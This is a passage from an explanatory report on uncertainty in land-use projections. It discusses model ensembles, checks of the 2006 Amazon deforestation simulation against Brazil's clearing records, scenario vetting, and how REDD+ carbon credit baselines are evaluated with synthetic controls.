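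They also checked whether the way they weighted and selected simulations had produced the result. Giving equal weight to each model instead of each simulation made little difference. Keeping only simulations with similar areas in 2010 increased the share explained by the scenario, but the model still explained at least as much. Removing extreme simulations also raised the scenario's share for forest. The general finding held in these checks, though the exact shares depend on which simulations a researcher includes.

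### Same totals, different maps

Prestele and colleagues also compared the maps for 2030 in pairs, using cells half a degree wide. Maps of different scenarios from the same model differed on at most 9% of the world's land, while any two models differed on at least 16%.

| Maps compared | Disagreement in 2030 (% of land) |
|---|---|
| Two scenarios, same model | Up to 9 |
| IMAGE and CAPS, the closest pair of maps from different models | 16 |
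| IMAGE and MAgPIE | 35 |
| IMAGE and GLOBIOM | 42 |
| IMAGE and LandSHIFT, the furthest apart | 48 |

The 16% figure is probably too low, because CAPS maps only cropland and pasture, which leaves fewer categories to disagree about. The global totals for each land use in IMAGE and MAgPIE differ by only 5% to 6% of the land area, so about 30 of their 35 percentage points of disagreement come from putting similar totals in different places.

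Much of the disagreement, however, is about how to classify land rather than how it will change. In most of the world, projections most often disagree about whether land is pasture or "other natural land". Two teams can expect the same dry grassland to stay as it is and still label it differently. Forest maps have a similar problem. Prestele and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which satellite-based maps of present forest differed on up to 13% of the Earth's land, mainly because they used different definitions of forest. The maps differed most where forest gives way to tundra or savannah, which is also where the projections vary most.

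Comparing changes since 2010 instead of total areas removes much but not all of this problem. Models often expand farmland from the edges of existing farmland, so a different starting map also leads to change in different places.

### When the model matters more but the scenarios still differ

A large share of variance due to the model doesn't necessarily make the scenarios indistinguishable. An invented example has two models and two scenarios, with cropland in millions of hectares:

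| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Model Y | 1,900 | 2,100 | 2,000 |

The total variance of the four results is the average variance within each model plus the variance between the models' averages:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

Here Y is the cropland area, M is the model, and E is the average over the models. The variance within models is 10,000 and the variance between them is 62,500, so the choice of model accounts for 86% of the total. Yet both models give 200 million hectares more cropland in scenario 2.

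If model Y's two results were swapped, the choice of model would still account for 86%, but the models would disagree about which scenario needs more cropland. Readers therefore also need to know whether the models respond to the scenarios in the same way. Prestele et al. and Alexander et al. did not separate this information from the residual.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) applies the same formula to climate models after subtracting each model's average over time, which makes the part between models zero. Subtracting 1,500 and 2,000 in the cropland example likewise leaves only the effect of the scenarios.

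Real models agree on some of these effects. In *Key determinants of global land-use projections*, six models ran the same pathways. All six projected less cropland in 2050 under SSP1 than under SSP2 (13% less on average) and more under SSP3 (8% more on average). Of the five models that reported pasture, four projected a decrease in SSP1 and four projected an increase in SSP3.

The agreement on direction matters because the standard farmland figures given earlier for the five pathways each come from a different model. The SSP1 figure comes from IMAGE and the SSP3 figure from AIM, for example, so the gap between them reflects differences between the models as well as between the scenarios. The six-model comparison supports the direction of that gap, at least to 2050, but not its exact size. Prestele and colleagues criticise the same practice in an earlier set of four climate scenarios, each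 produced by a different model.

The comparison also helps to explain why the sizes differ. If agricultural productivity rises by 10%, cropland shrinks by about 8% in the GCAM model but by only about 2% in IMPACT. The models also represent land regulation and trade differently. Researchers could try to settle some of these differences by studying, for instance, how much land farmers gave up when yields rose in the past.

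### Consequences for carbon, wildlife and crops

Differences between land-use models carry over into the ecological studies that use their projections. In *Comparing the impact of future cropland expansion on global biodiversity*, Molotoks, Henry and colleagues (2020) used three models (IMAGE, GLOBIOM and PLUMv2), each of which simulated the scenarios SSP1, SSP2 and SSP3. They overlaid the new cropland projected for 2010–2050 on maps of carbon and wildlife, then estimated how much of the variation in the results came from the choice of model and how much from the scenario.

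| Effect of new cropland | Explained by model (%) | Explained by pathway (%) | Unexplained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon lost from vegetation | 69.7 | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| Carbon lost from soil | 62.1 | 27.2 | 10.7 |
| Sites holding a threatened species' last population | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.1 |
| New cropland in hotspots of rare plants | 83.9 | 11.2 | 4.9 |

The choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of pathway for every measure, including three for birds, mammals and amphibians. But SSP1 had the lowest carbon losses and threatened the fewest last-refuge sites in all three models. Because the comparison was balanced, any difference between the models in the effect of a pathway is part of the unexplained variation. That variation is small for carbon in vegetation, so the models respond to the pathways fairly similarly. It is larger for the last-refuge sites, where the exact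 location of new cropland matters more.

The models disagreed more about which places would be most affected. GLOBIOM put much of the new cropland in West Africa and the Brazilian savannah, while PLUMv2 showed the greatest effect in South-East Asia. A conservation group could therefore use these results to argue for SSP1's policies with some confidence, but relying on a single model's map to choose where to buy land would be risky.

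Even the estimated benefits of SSP1 vary with the land-use dataset. Malbranque and colleagues calculated how much carbon plants regrowing on abandoned farmland would store by 2050, after subtracting losses from clearing. Under SSP1 the gain was 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon with one dataset and more than twice that with another.

Bayer, Fuchs and colleagues, in *Diverging land-use projections cause large variability in their impacts on ecosystems*, ran 16 projections to 2040 through a single vegetation model with the same climate, so the spread in the results comes almost entirely from the land-use inputs. World crop production rose by 31.2% ± 12.2%, and carbon in vegetation by 9.2% ± 4.1%. The spread includes the effect of the scenarios as well as model error, because the projections follow different storylines. Some aim to store carbon or protect nature, and they ought to give different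 results.

Bayer and colleagues also compared the projections with recent history. In some projections, land changed faster than it had before or in the opposite direction, and they considered several of these patterns questionable. A scenario may be meant to break with the past, but a break needs more explanation if nothing in the storyline would cause it.

### What an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a set of simulations that researchers analyse together. Its spread measures how much the simulations differ from one another, not how far they are from what will happen. If two models use the same assumptions and definitions but give different maps, at least one map must be wrong, but both may be wrong even if the maps agree.

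For example, all three Lucknow runs for 2030 predict almost no building away from the existing city, although some real growth happens there. Because the runs share this error, the spread between them doesn't reveal it, and many more runs of the same network probably wouldn't either. Adding a model that can start new settlements, such as SLEUTH or PLUS, to the ensemble would be more useful.

Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ. Alexander and colleagues note that models of the same type often share assumptions and data. Their collection covered 18 of the 23 suitable models they knew of, but most of the simulations followed one of two families of scenarios, and none of those submitted for six of the models included the effects of climate change. They warn that the true range of outcomes could be wider.

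*TerraNostra-Bench* (2026) recommends using ensembles of land-use inputs to study systematically how land-use uncertainty affects how much carbon land absorbs. This works best if researchers choose the ensemble members to cover known sources of uncertainty. A collection of whatever simulations teams have available is not a random sample of possible futures. The range of 930 to 2,670 million hectares for 2100 contains 95% of the simulations, but that doesn't mean it has a 95% chance of containing the real figure. Researchers separately dispute whether scenarios should be assigned probabilities.

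The spread can also shrink because fewer simulations remain. Of the 75 simulations, 39 stop before 2100. In the smaller collection, the variation in pasture and forest falls in several regions after 2050, when some models drop out. This fall does not mean that the forests of 2100 are easier to predict than those of 2050.

A steady spread can be a bad sign even when the ensemble keeps the same members. The range of global pasture and forest projections changes little over time, although uncertainty should grow. Alexander and colleagues suspect that the models leave out some causes of land-use change. For example, many models derive changes in forest from changes in farmland and ignore the demand for wood.

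Giving every model the same starting map would narrow the spread too. It would make the effects of scenarios and model rules easier to compare, but if the map were wrong, every projection would start with the same error, and comparing the projections would no longer reveal it. Alexander and colleagues warn that standardising the maps could create false certainty. They want modellers to represent the uncertainty in present land use instead, and climate researchers to use several land-use models.

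The most useful design for choosing between policies has several models each run all the scenarios. Readers can then see how many models agree on the direction of a policy's effect, and how much its size varies between them. A map of agreement can also show where the result depends least on the assumptions. *Assessing spatial uncertainties of land allocation* (2012) found that some European regions were more certain than others to follow a particular course of land-use change, whatever the large-scale assumptions. A planner in such a region has less need to know which scenario will come true, although the prediction still depends on the model's rules.

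## Old projections checked against what happened

Once a projection's date has passed, anyone can compare it with what happened, and its makers can't have used the outcome to adjust their model. The Amazon is a good place to start because a well-known set of projections from 2006 runs to 2050, and Brazil has official annual records of forest clearing since 1988.

### The 2006 simulation

Soares-Filho, Nepstad and colleagues (2006), in *Modelling conservation in the Amazon basin*, simulated forest clearing across the basin year by year. Their model, SimAmazonia 1, first calculates how much forest people clear in each of 47 subregions. The team estimated a clearing rate for each subregion from satellite maps of 1997 to 2002, the schedule for paving roads, and existing and planned protected areas. Closeness to paved highways influences these rates most. Clearing speeds up as the highways come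 closer, then slows when unprotected forest becomes scarce.

A cellular automaton then allocates the clearing to one-square-kilometre cells based on roads, rivers, towns, zoning and physical features. A separate part of the program adds minor roads as the simulation runs.

The team ran eight scenarios. In "business as usual", recent trends continue, crews pave every scheduled highway, few landowners keep the forest reserves the law requires, and governments create no new protected areas. People can clear up to 40% of the forest inside protected areas and up to 85% outside them. In "governance", Brazil expands its protected areas from 32% to 41% of its Amazon forest and keeps them intact, and people can clear at most half of the forest elsewhere. The clearing rate rises at first because of new paving, then declines. The other six scenarios test individual highways and some of the conservation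 measures.

Dense forest covered 5.3 million square kilometres of the Amazon basin in 2003. It was projected to shrink to 3.2 million by 2050 under the business-as-usual scenario and 4.5 million under the governance scenario. Expanding the protected areas without better enforcement was projected to reduce new clearing by only 7% compared with business as usual.

Soares-Filho and colleagues described the eight scenarios as covering a plausible range of futures. But they also wrote that current trends "will eliminate" 40% of the forest by 2050, which a reader could easily take as a forecast.

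### Brazil's clearing record

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) maps clearing in the Legal Amazon, an administrative region of nine states. Each mapping year runs from August to July. Clearing reached a peak in 2004, fell sharply until 2012 and then rose again, with a surge between 2019 and 2022. It has since dropped to the lowest level on record.

| Year | Forest cleared (square kilometres) |
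|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | More than 45,000 in total, or 11,250 a year |
| 2023 | 9,064 |
| 2024 | 6,518 |
| 2025 | 5,796 (estimate) |
| 2026 | 3,335 (estimate) |

The total for 2019–2022 is from ABC News's *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal*, the 2025 estimate is from INPE (2025), and the 2026 estimate is from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026).

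The estimates may change a little, because INPE bases them on the areas where it expects most of the clearing and examines the rest later. For 2024, the revision raised the figure by 3.7%. A similar one would add about 120 square kilometres to the 2026 estimate.

INPE counts only the complete loss of old-growth forest, in patches larger than 6.25 hectares. It does not count degradation, in which logging or fire thins the forest without destroying it. The 2006 simulation also left out degradation, so the comparison is fair, but neither set of figures measures the full harm to the forest. ABC News reports that degradation affects about 40% of the Amazon and has outpaced clearing in recent years.

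### Comparing like with like

The simulation covers the whole basin, but the official record covers only Brazil's part, so their totals are not directly comparable. One workaround is to calculate how much of the projected loss would have to be in Brazil for the projection to match the record.

Recent clearing has been far slower than the business-as-usual average. That scenario projects a loss of 2.1 million square kilometres of forest across the basin in 47 years, or about 44,700 a year. Brazil lost about 8,700 a year from 2019 to 2026, a period that includes the worst years of the recent surge. That pace would match the scenario only if Brazil accounted for just a fifth of the projected loss, but the simulation places most clearing in the eastern Amazon, which is largely Brazilian, and leaves large blocks of forest outside Brazil mostly intact.

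Clearing in Brazil has probably been slower than the governance scenario's average too. That scenario projects a loss of 0.8 million square kilometres, or about 17,000 a year, which is about twice Brazil's actual 8,700. Brazil's pace has therefore been lower than projected unless almost half of the scenario's clearing is outside Brazil.

These are averages over 47 years, and the clearing rate varies over time in both scenarios. The calculation also leaves out the years around the 2004 peak. The projections for 2050 could still prove more accurate than they look now. Brazil would clear another 80,000 square kilometres by 2050 at the 2026 rate, but at least 270,000 at the 2019–2022 rate.

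### Errors in the amount

Dalla-Nora, Aguiar and colleagues (2014) found the same problem in other models of the Amazon. In *Why have land use change models for the Amazon failed to capture...*, they concluded that no published projection had plausibly captured land-use change there over the previous decade. They looked for the explanation in the structure of the models, especially in how each one calculated demand for land.

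In the thesis *Modeling the interplay between global and regional drivers on Amazon deforestation*, Dalla Nora argues that earlier models represented either global forces, such as world demand for food, or regional ones, such as land policy, but not both. SimAmazonia seems to represent only regional forces, since it bases its clearing rates on past trends, roads and protected areas. Dalla Nora instead uses a model of the world economy to calculate demand for land from both world markets and Brazilian policy, then a second model to map the resulting changes in land use.

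This approach can also show clearing moving from one region to another. In Dalla Nora's simulations, protecting the Amazon could increase the cleared area of the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, by 43% by 2050. The latest annual figures do not show such a shift. According to INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia*, clearing fell by 41.8% in the Amazon and by 23.8% in the Cerrado. But one year is weak evidence against a projection for 2050, and Cerrado clearing might have fallen further if the Amazon had not been protected.

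It is less clear that better demand figures would have predicted the decline in the Amazon. *Deforestation in the Amazon and macroeconomic variables* (2026), which covers 2000–2023, found that increases in prices and the real exchange rate led to more clearing over time. That supports including world markets in the models. But an earlier analysis, mentioned in the section on drivers, found no statistical evidence that any economic variable had systematically caused the changes in clearing.

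Changes in Brazil's federal policy match the timing of changes in clearing fairly well. Clearing fell after the government launched a plan against deforestation in 2004, surged while the plan was shelved under President Jair Bolsonaro, and fell again after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived it in 2023. Three changes in the expected direction are better evidence of a policy effect than one, although clearing had already begun to rise before Bolsonaro took office in 2019.

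It is also hard to explain the latest fall in deforestation by weak demand. Márcio Astrini, who directs a network of Brazilian environmental groups, told the Associated Press that farm production and exports had been setting records while deforestation fell. A model that forecast food demand perfectly could still have projected too much clearing if it assumed that more production requires clearing more forest.

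Soares-Filho and colleagues doubted that law enforcement alone could reduce deforestation as much as their governance scenario projected. They expected more from foreign buyers who demanded better land management. The recent fall in deforestation is consistent with enforcement playing a larger role than they expected, because the revived plan restored penalties for illegal clearing detected by satellite, which many see as the most effective measure. But the plan also uses financial incentives, and INPE notes that private agreements on soy and beef rely on its maps, so the effect of enforcement alone can't be determined from the record.

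If policy was the main cause, a forecaster needed to predict politics as well as farming. The Science Panel for the Amazon says state policy helped reduce deforestation significantly, but warns that such policies are vulnerable to changes of government. A forecaster who in 2022 extended the average of the previous four years would have projected at least 45,000 square kilometres of clearing for 2023–2026, at least 82% more than the recorded total of about 24,700. Extending Lucknow's growth rates of the 2000s into the next decade gives almost the same error. Whether a change of policy excuses a wrong projection is covered in the next section.

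### Errors in the place

A model can get the amount of clearing wrong and still identify the places most at risk. Rosa and colleagues tested this by comparing projections for the Brazilian Amazon with INPE's maps of 2003–2010. They measured the match, which is the share of cleared cells that a model had predicted correctly:

match = hits / observed change

The match was between 0% and 3% for single years, and reached between 1% and 10% by 2010 for all clearing since the start of each simulation. By the same measure, the weighted attention network for Lucknow scored 33%, although it predicted a different kind of change over a different period.

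The yearly scores are so low partly because the model had to get the year right as well as the cell. Between 2000 and 2023, INPE did not observe an average of about 277,000 square kilometres a year, so it probably recorded some clearing late. A model that predicted such a clearing in the correct year would have scored a false alarm for that year and a miss for the year INPE recorded it.

The match also depends on the amount of simulated change, because false alarms do not lower it. In every paper with several scenarios, the one with more clearing scored higher. The business-as-usual scenario therefore matched better than the governance scenario, but this is not evidence that its assumptions were closer to the truth. Rosa and colleagues warn that this can give a misleading impression of accuracy.

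A model that clears a random 7% of the forest will correctly predict about 7% of the real clearing, whatever the real total. At its average rate over 47 years, the business-as-usual scenario would clear nearly 7% of the basin's forest in eight years. Its rate may have been lower in the early years, but a match of a few per cent still doesn't show that the model has skill.

Allowing for near misses improved the results a great deal. Rosa and colleagues drew a zone one cell wide around the predicted clearing and counted the actual clearing that fell inside it. The cumulative match then reached 32%, 33% and 42% for the better simulations. With a zone 50 cells wide, the match was nearly 100%.

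The widest zone, at 50 cells, is far too large. In SimAmazonia it extends 50 kilometres, so each predicted cell covers a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres, and fewer than a thousand well-spaced cells could cover all the forest in the basin. The one-cell zone is more informative, but its width varies from 250 metres in one model to five kilometres in another. With either zone, a model still scores better by predicting more clearing.

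The 2006 simulation was more accurate about which broad regions were at risk. Soares-Filho and colleagues expected clearing to concentrate in the eastern Amazon and along a highway from Rondônia into Acre, in the south-west. They also projected heavy losses in the dry forests of Mato Grosso. In 2024, Mato Grosso and the eastern states of Pará, Maranhão, Tocantins and Amapá accounted for 62% of Brazil's Amazon clearing, and Rondônia and Acre for another 12%.

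This is still an easy test, because the states are huge and the farming frontier had already reached several of them when the simulation began. A forecaster could have named most of the states without a model. The broad pattern would have helped a government choose which states to patrol, but the map would have been of little help to a ranger choosing which square kilometre to visit.

Not all of these comparisons tested true forecasts. One of the three papers that supplied maps appeared in 2012 and was scored on its projections for 2009 and 2010, so its authors could have known the outcome. The other two appeared in 2006 and 2007.

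### Checking a city forecast

The SLEUTH simulation of Pisa described earlier runs to 2027, so researchers will soon be able to compare its projected urban growth with a real map. SLEUTH has no demand figure to correct beforehand, so the comparison would test both the amount of growth and its location.

Because modellers run SLEUTH many times, they can also check whether the share of runs in which a cell becomes built-up works as a probability. Suppose 1,000 cells each became built-up in 60 of 100 runs, and another 1,000 each did so in 20 of 100. If these shares were good probabilities, about 600 cells in the first group and 200 in the second would actually become built-up.

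If the real numbers are 300 and 100, the model predicted twice as much growth as occurred but ranked the two groups correctly. If they are 400 and 400, it got the total right but doesn't separate the likelier cells from the others. In the first case, a planner could correct the model by halving its predicted growth, but in the second, the planner couldn't use it to choose between the two groups.

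Checking an old projection against what happened requires the original frequency map. A picture in a report may show the general direction of growth, but it doesn't give the value in each cell. Rerunning the model can recreate the map only if someone has kept the original input maps and coefficients without updating them with later information.

### World cropland and the global pathways

The shared socioeconomic pathways described earlier start from 2005, so about two decades of each are now in the past, but world totals of farmland don't yet show clearly which pathway the world has followed.

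Under SSP2, cropland grows by 231 million hectares between 2005 and 2100. At a steady pace, that would be about 49 million hectares by 2025. But the estimates of 2010 cropland that Alexander and colleagues collected spanned a range of about 360 million hectares. A projection could therefore look wrong just because it started from a different map.

Comparing changes since 2005 instead of totals would partly solve this problem. But a country's revision of its statistics would still look like a change in land use, and large regional errors could cancel out, leaving the world total correct.

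Two decades may be too short to choose between even the most different pathways, SSP1 and SSP3, although they differ enormously by 2100. If farmland changed steadily, its area in 2025 would be about 170 million hectares (3.5%) smaller than in 2005 under SSP1 and about 230 million hectares (4.6%) larger under SSP3. The real projections don't follow straight lines, so these figures are only illustrative.

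### Scenarios that contradict the record

Scenario databases use a simpler check, called historical vetting. It compares the early years of each scenario with recorded data and marks those that differ too much. Riahi, Clarke and colleagues, in *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, applied it to energy use and to carbon dioxide from energy and industry in 1,595 scenarios. They did not test any land variables, but their results for coal show how such a check works:

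| Year of coal use | Passed | Failed | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,482 | 0 | 113 |
| 2015 | 1,535 | 0 | 60 |
| 2020 | 1,582 | 1 | 12 |
| 2025 | 572 | 966 | 57 |

Scenarios passed if they differed from the record by no more than 25%, or 40% in 2020 because of the pandemic. Failures probably jumped in 2025 because many modelling teams already had data for the earlier years when they built their scenarios, while 2025 was still in the future. A match in 2010 or 2015 may therefore show only that a team entered the right data.

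A scenario can fail even if its energy model was good. For example, one in which governments cut coal use quickly after 2020 could fail because they didn't. Riahi and colleagues leave failed scenarios out of their main results, whatever the reason.

Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) maintain a shared set of these rules, *Scenario Evaluation Criteria*, so that research groups can apply the same standards. The historical checks in the IAM Consortium's *Summary* of one edition cover only energy and industrial emissions. The consortium's updated list, *Descriptions*, adds land areas, emissions from land and farming, crop yields and food supply.

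| Quantity | Allowed difference in 2010, 2015 and 2020 | Allowed difference in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from forestry and land-use change | 20% | 30% |
| Area of cropland | 20% | 30% |
| Areas of other land cover | 10% | 20% |

These margins are wide because the records are uncertain. For land emissions, the criteria use whichever of three datasets is most lenient. Suppose the lowest dataset gives 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and the highest gives 6 billion. If the lowest sets the lower limit and the highest sets the upper one, a 20% margin allows anything from 3.2 to 7.2 billion tonnes. Two scenarios could both pass even if one has more than twice the emissions of the other.

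The check for 2025 is weaker still, because it uses the 2020 figure as its reference value. A scenario with no land-use change since 2020 would pass easily. SSP1 and SSP3 would too, in the straight-line calculation above, if their starting areas were right. The land criteria therefore can't show which storyline the world is following.

According to the criteria, a scenario that fails "is or has become impossible". That is true of the scenario as a whole, because it is wrong about 2020, but the later trend it describes might still be possible from a different starting point. The database keeps such scenarios for study. It hides them by default, but users can choose to show them, according to Scenario Compass Initiative's *Methodology*.

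The updated list also flags scenarios whose near-term changes would be unprecedented. It flags worldwide deforestation above 16 million hectares a year, the average rate of the 1990s, and forest expansion above 10 million hectares a year. These flags are warnings about feasibility, separate from the historical checks. They help identify extreme assumptions, but real events sometimes break records. A similar rule for Brazil that flagged any clearing rate below the lowest on record would have flagged the actual rate for 2026.

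### Why so few projections get checked

The Brazilian Amazon has unusually good records, yet Rosa and colleagues could test maps from only three papers, out of 21 models for the region. They obtained maps from four more models, but only for years that had not yet arrived, such as 2020. Projections are often made decades ahead, and by the time they can be checked, the researchers who made them may have moved on to other models.

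Many old projection maps are also hard to get. Rosa and colleagues requested results for all 48 tropical models in their review, writing up to three times for each, and obtained them for 25. Newer work was no easier to get: they obtained results for only 5 of the 12 papers published after 2010. The published descriptions of 19 of the 48 models lacked at least one important piece of information needed to repeat the work.

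Besides the old map, a researcher needs a later one that uses the same categories and similar methods, since a new method can create apparent change. Brazil's long deforestation series is valuable for this reason. INPE now maps clearings larger than one hectare, but it still excludes those of 6.25 hectares or less from the annual rate so that new figures remain comparable with those since 1988.

A public archive would solve part of the problem. The IAM Consortium's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites all modelling teams to deposit scenarios that run to at least 2040, partly to support the next IPCC assessment. Researchers could then check each scenario's early years as new data arrive. They would also need the original maps, with the date of every input, to check where land changed as well as how much. Rosa and colleagues had to set aside four Amazon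 models, but any projections those models made for 2020 are now old enough to test.

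## Projections whose conditions never came about

Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon has been much slower than the 2006 business-as-usual scenario projected. The scenario was based on the assumption that recent trends would continue, but Brazil's policy changed. A defender could say that the projection was never wrong, because its conditions never came about.

### When the condition fails

The defence is logically correct, because an outcome contradicts a statement of the form "if A happens, the map will be M" only when A happens and the map is not M.

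If a projection can be wrong only when its conditions come about, then someone who projected in 2006 that the Amazon would lose every tree by 2010 if trends continued was not wrong, because the trends did not continue. Modellers mean something stronger, that if the trends had continued, the forest would have shrunk about as much as they projected. That claim can be false, but the clearing record alone can't settle whether it is, because nobody observed the Amazon under those conditions.

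The conditions may also have been unlikely from the start. The business-as-usual scenario for the Amazon had four main conditions, including that every scheduled highway would be paved. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%. The true figure could be higher, because a government that neglects one conservation measure may neglect the others.

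The label "business as usual" implies that a scenario's conditions are the most likely ones. A modeller who chooses that label, or who uses the map to argue for a policy or a payment, relies on those conditions as well as on the model. If the conditions then do not come about, it is fair to count that as an error.

Vague conditions let a modeller explain away any result. In Lucknow, "if current trends continue" could mean the growth rates of the 1990s or the much faster ones of the 2000s. Readers learn more from a projection if its conditions are quantities that anyone can measure later, such as the population in 2020 or the length of paved road in each district.

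### Rerunning the model with the true inputs

When the conditions assumed in a projection can later be measured, a researcher can rerun the same model with the true values. Suppose that in 2010 a planner projected Lucknow's built-up land in 2020 by assuming a population of 4.5 million and 65 square metres of built-up land per person. The result is about 293 square kilometres, 31 less than the 324 observed. Rerunning the model with the actual population of about 4.9 million gives 319, so the wrong population accounts for 26 square kilometres of the shortfall and the wrong figure for land per person accounts for the other 5.

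A rerun can also show that a projection was right by luck. A planner who assumed 4.5 million people and 72 square metres per person would have projected the correct area, 324 square kilometres. With the true population, the same 72 square metres per person gives 353 square kilometres.

The researcher must change only the inputs, because retuning the rules would fit the model to the outcome it is being tested against. Some true inputs already contain part of that outcome, as a 2020 population map of Lucknow would. A Markov chain can't be tested this way, because its only inputs besides the starting areas are the transition rates, and the true rates reproduce the observed areas exactly, whatever caused the change.

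Researchers can also test a model in places where its assumptions held. The 2006 Amazon simulation calculated clearing separately for 47 subregions, so researchers could select those where governments paved the roads on schedule and added no reserves, then compare projected with actual clearing. A match would support the model, but only for similar subregions, because governments don't choose where to pave roads at random.

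### Simulating a past that did not happen

Modellers can also run a model over a past period with one event removed, such as a new airport, and compare the result with what happened. *Review of counterfactual land change modeling for causal inference* (2023) found only 13 studies that met its criteria, which included comparing the simulation with observed land change in places or years that the event did not affect. Suppose a city grew by 60 square kilometres and the model gives 50 without the airport. If the model was wrong by 15 in the years before the airport, the difference of 10 is too small to attribute to the airport.

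Such simulations can correct a simple before-and-after comparison. One study in the review found that the international airport in Hangzhou, China, slowed development in the short term, an effect that satellite maps from before and after did not show. Another simulated the San Francisco Bay Area as if its open land had not been protected and found little effect on the housing supply, because most of the protected land was steep or poorly drained and few houses would have been built there anyway.

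The choice of model can affect alternative histories as much as it affects scenarios of the future. One study used four models with the same drivers to produce 21 alternative histories of one area, and the results varied widely with the model's structure and the calibration period. According to one review, prediction errors can be as large as the effect the modeller wants to measure where land use changes quickly.

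### Projections that help to prevent what they describe

A projection of heavy clearing may turn out too high because it prompted a government to protect the forest. Anyone who publishes an alarming projection can offer this excuse, so it needs evidence. Officials must have known about the projection before they acted, and clearing must have fallen more where they acted than in similar forest where they did not. There should also be some sign that they would not have acted without the projection, which is the hardest to show.

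Brazil launched its plan against deforestation in 2004, two years before the Amazon simulation appeared, so the simulation can't have prompted the plan. The simulation may still have influenced later decisions.

An agency that uses forecasts to direct its rangers could measure the effect of patrols with an experiment. Suppose a map marks 1,000 forest cells, each with a 50% chance of clearing in the next six months, and the agency patrols a random 500. If people clear 250 of the unpatrolled cells and 100 of the patrolled ones, the forecast was accurate and the patrols saved about 150 cells. If people clear 100 in each group, the forecast was too high and the patrols made no difference. Without the unpatrolled group, the agency would see 100 cleared cells out of 500 in both cases and couldn't tell whether the patrols had worked. The experiment would exaggerate the benefit if patrols caused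 people to clear unpatrolled cells instead.

### How carbon projects set their baselines

Carbon credits for avoided deforestation reward people for preventing forest clearing that was projected to happen. The projects are called REDD+, for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. A project's credits equal the emissions projected in its baseline, minus the emissions from the clearing that took place, minus an allowance for leakage, which is clearing that the project has pushed elsewhere.

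If little of the forest is cleared, the project may have worked, or nobody may have planned to clear it. The owner earns the same carbon credits either way. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Andreas Kontoleon, an economist who has studied the credits, described them as "essentially predicting whether someone will chop down a tree, and selling that prediction".

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, describe how the first generation of projects predicted the clearing that would happen without them. The developer chose a "reference area" of forest outside the project, measured its past clearing, and projected that clearing forward using an average, a fitted trend or a simulation. The result became the project's baseline, which usually stayed fixed for ten years. Developers could choose among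 four approved methods. Two required the reference area's exposure to causes of clearing to be within 10% of the range in the project, a third allowed 20%, and the fourth set no limit.

The projects' simulation models had often done badly in tests on past clearing, with figures of merit no higher than 11.7% in the nine cases mentioned earlier. Where people clear 1.5% of a forest, random placement scores about 0.8%, so 11.7% is well above chance, although a score of 0.06% is not. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) are therefore too sweeping when they say, in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, that such scores make many baselines no more reliable than random guessing.

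### Building a comparison from similar forest

A synthetic control is a weighted average of unprotected forests, chosen so that its clearing before the project began matches the project's. Researchers then observe what happens in those same forests afterwards. An invented example uses two of them, each given half the weight:

| Total clearing since year 0 (hectares) | Year 5 | Year 10, project starts | Year 15 |
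|---|---|---|---|
| Forest A | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Forest B | 14 | 28 | 40 |
| Synthetic control | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Project | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| Project's baseline | | 20 | 60 |

The project claims to have saved 34 hectares (60 − 26), but the comparison supports only 4 (30 − 26). If a new law or a fall in beef prices slows clearing across the region, clearing in forests A and B will slow too, but the baseline will stay the same. The synthetic control can therefore partly replace a rerun with true inputs, without needing a model of how laws and prices affect clearing. This works only if forests A and B respond to those changes as the project's forest would have without the project.

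In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues applied this method to 12 projects certified under the Verified Carbon Standard. For most of the projects, they took the comparison forests from a national register of rural properties. They required each property to be at least 90% forest at the start, and preferred those in the same state as the project and within 25% of its size. They matched the properties to the projects on past clearing, slope, soil, distances to towns and roads, and nearby land use.

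The team tested the method by fitting it to the first half of the years before each project and predicting the second half, which worked reasonably well for 10 of the 12 projects. It also ran placebo tests by building synthetic controls for properties that had no project. Any gap between such a property and its control must be noise, so a real effect should be larger than these gaps.

Four projects consistently had less clearing than their synthetic controls, but only one of them, Maísa, differed clearly from the placebos. Even at Maísa, nearly 40% of the credits issued might not represent real savings. The 12 projects could have generated up to 24.8 million credits by 2017 under their own baselines, and the standard had certified 5.4 million of these.

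The baselines were too high mainly because eleven of them assumed past clearing rates would continue, and clearing then fell across the Brazilian Amazon for reasons that had little to do with the projects. The exception was the Suruí project, in an Indigenous territory, which took its baseline from a model built with local people. Only this baseline was lower than the clearing in its synthetic control. This is a single case, however, and its synthetic control was one of the two that had fitted poorly.

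### The 2023 study

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) extended the test to Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, where there had been no comparable nationwide fall in clearing. This time they compared each project with circles of the same area, placed at random across the country. They dropped five of the 31 project sites because the comparison was poor.

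Six of the remaining 26 sites showed some evidence of reduced clearing, mostly in Peru and none in the three African countries. The team also estimated average effects by region:

| Region | Estimated reduction (hectares a year per project) | Clearing in the average baseline (hectares a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 686 | 3,661 |
| Three African countries | 412 | 2,700 |
| Colombia | 49 | 2,550 |

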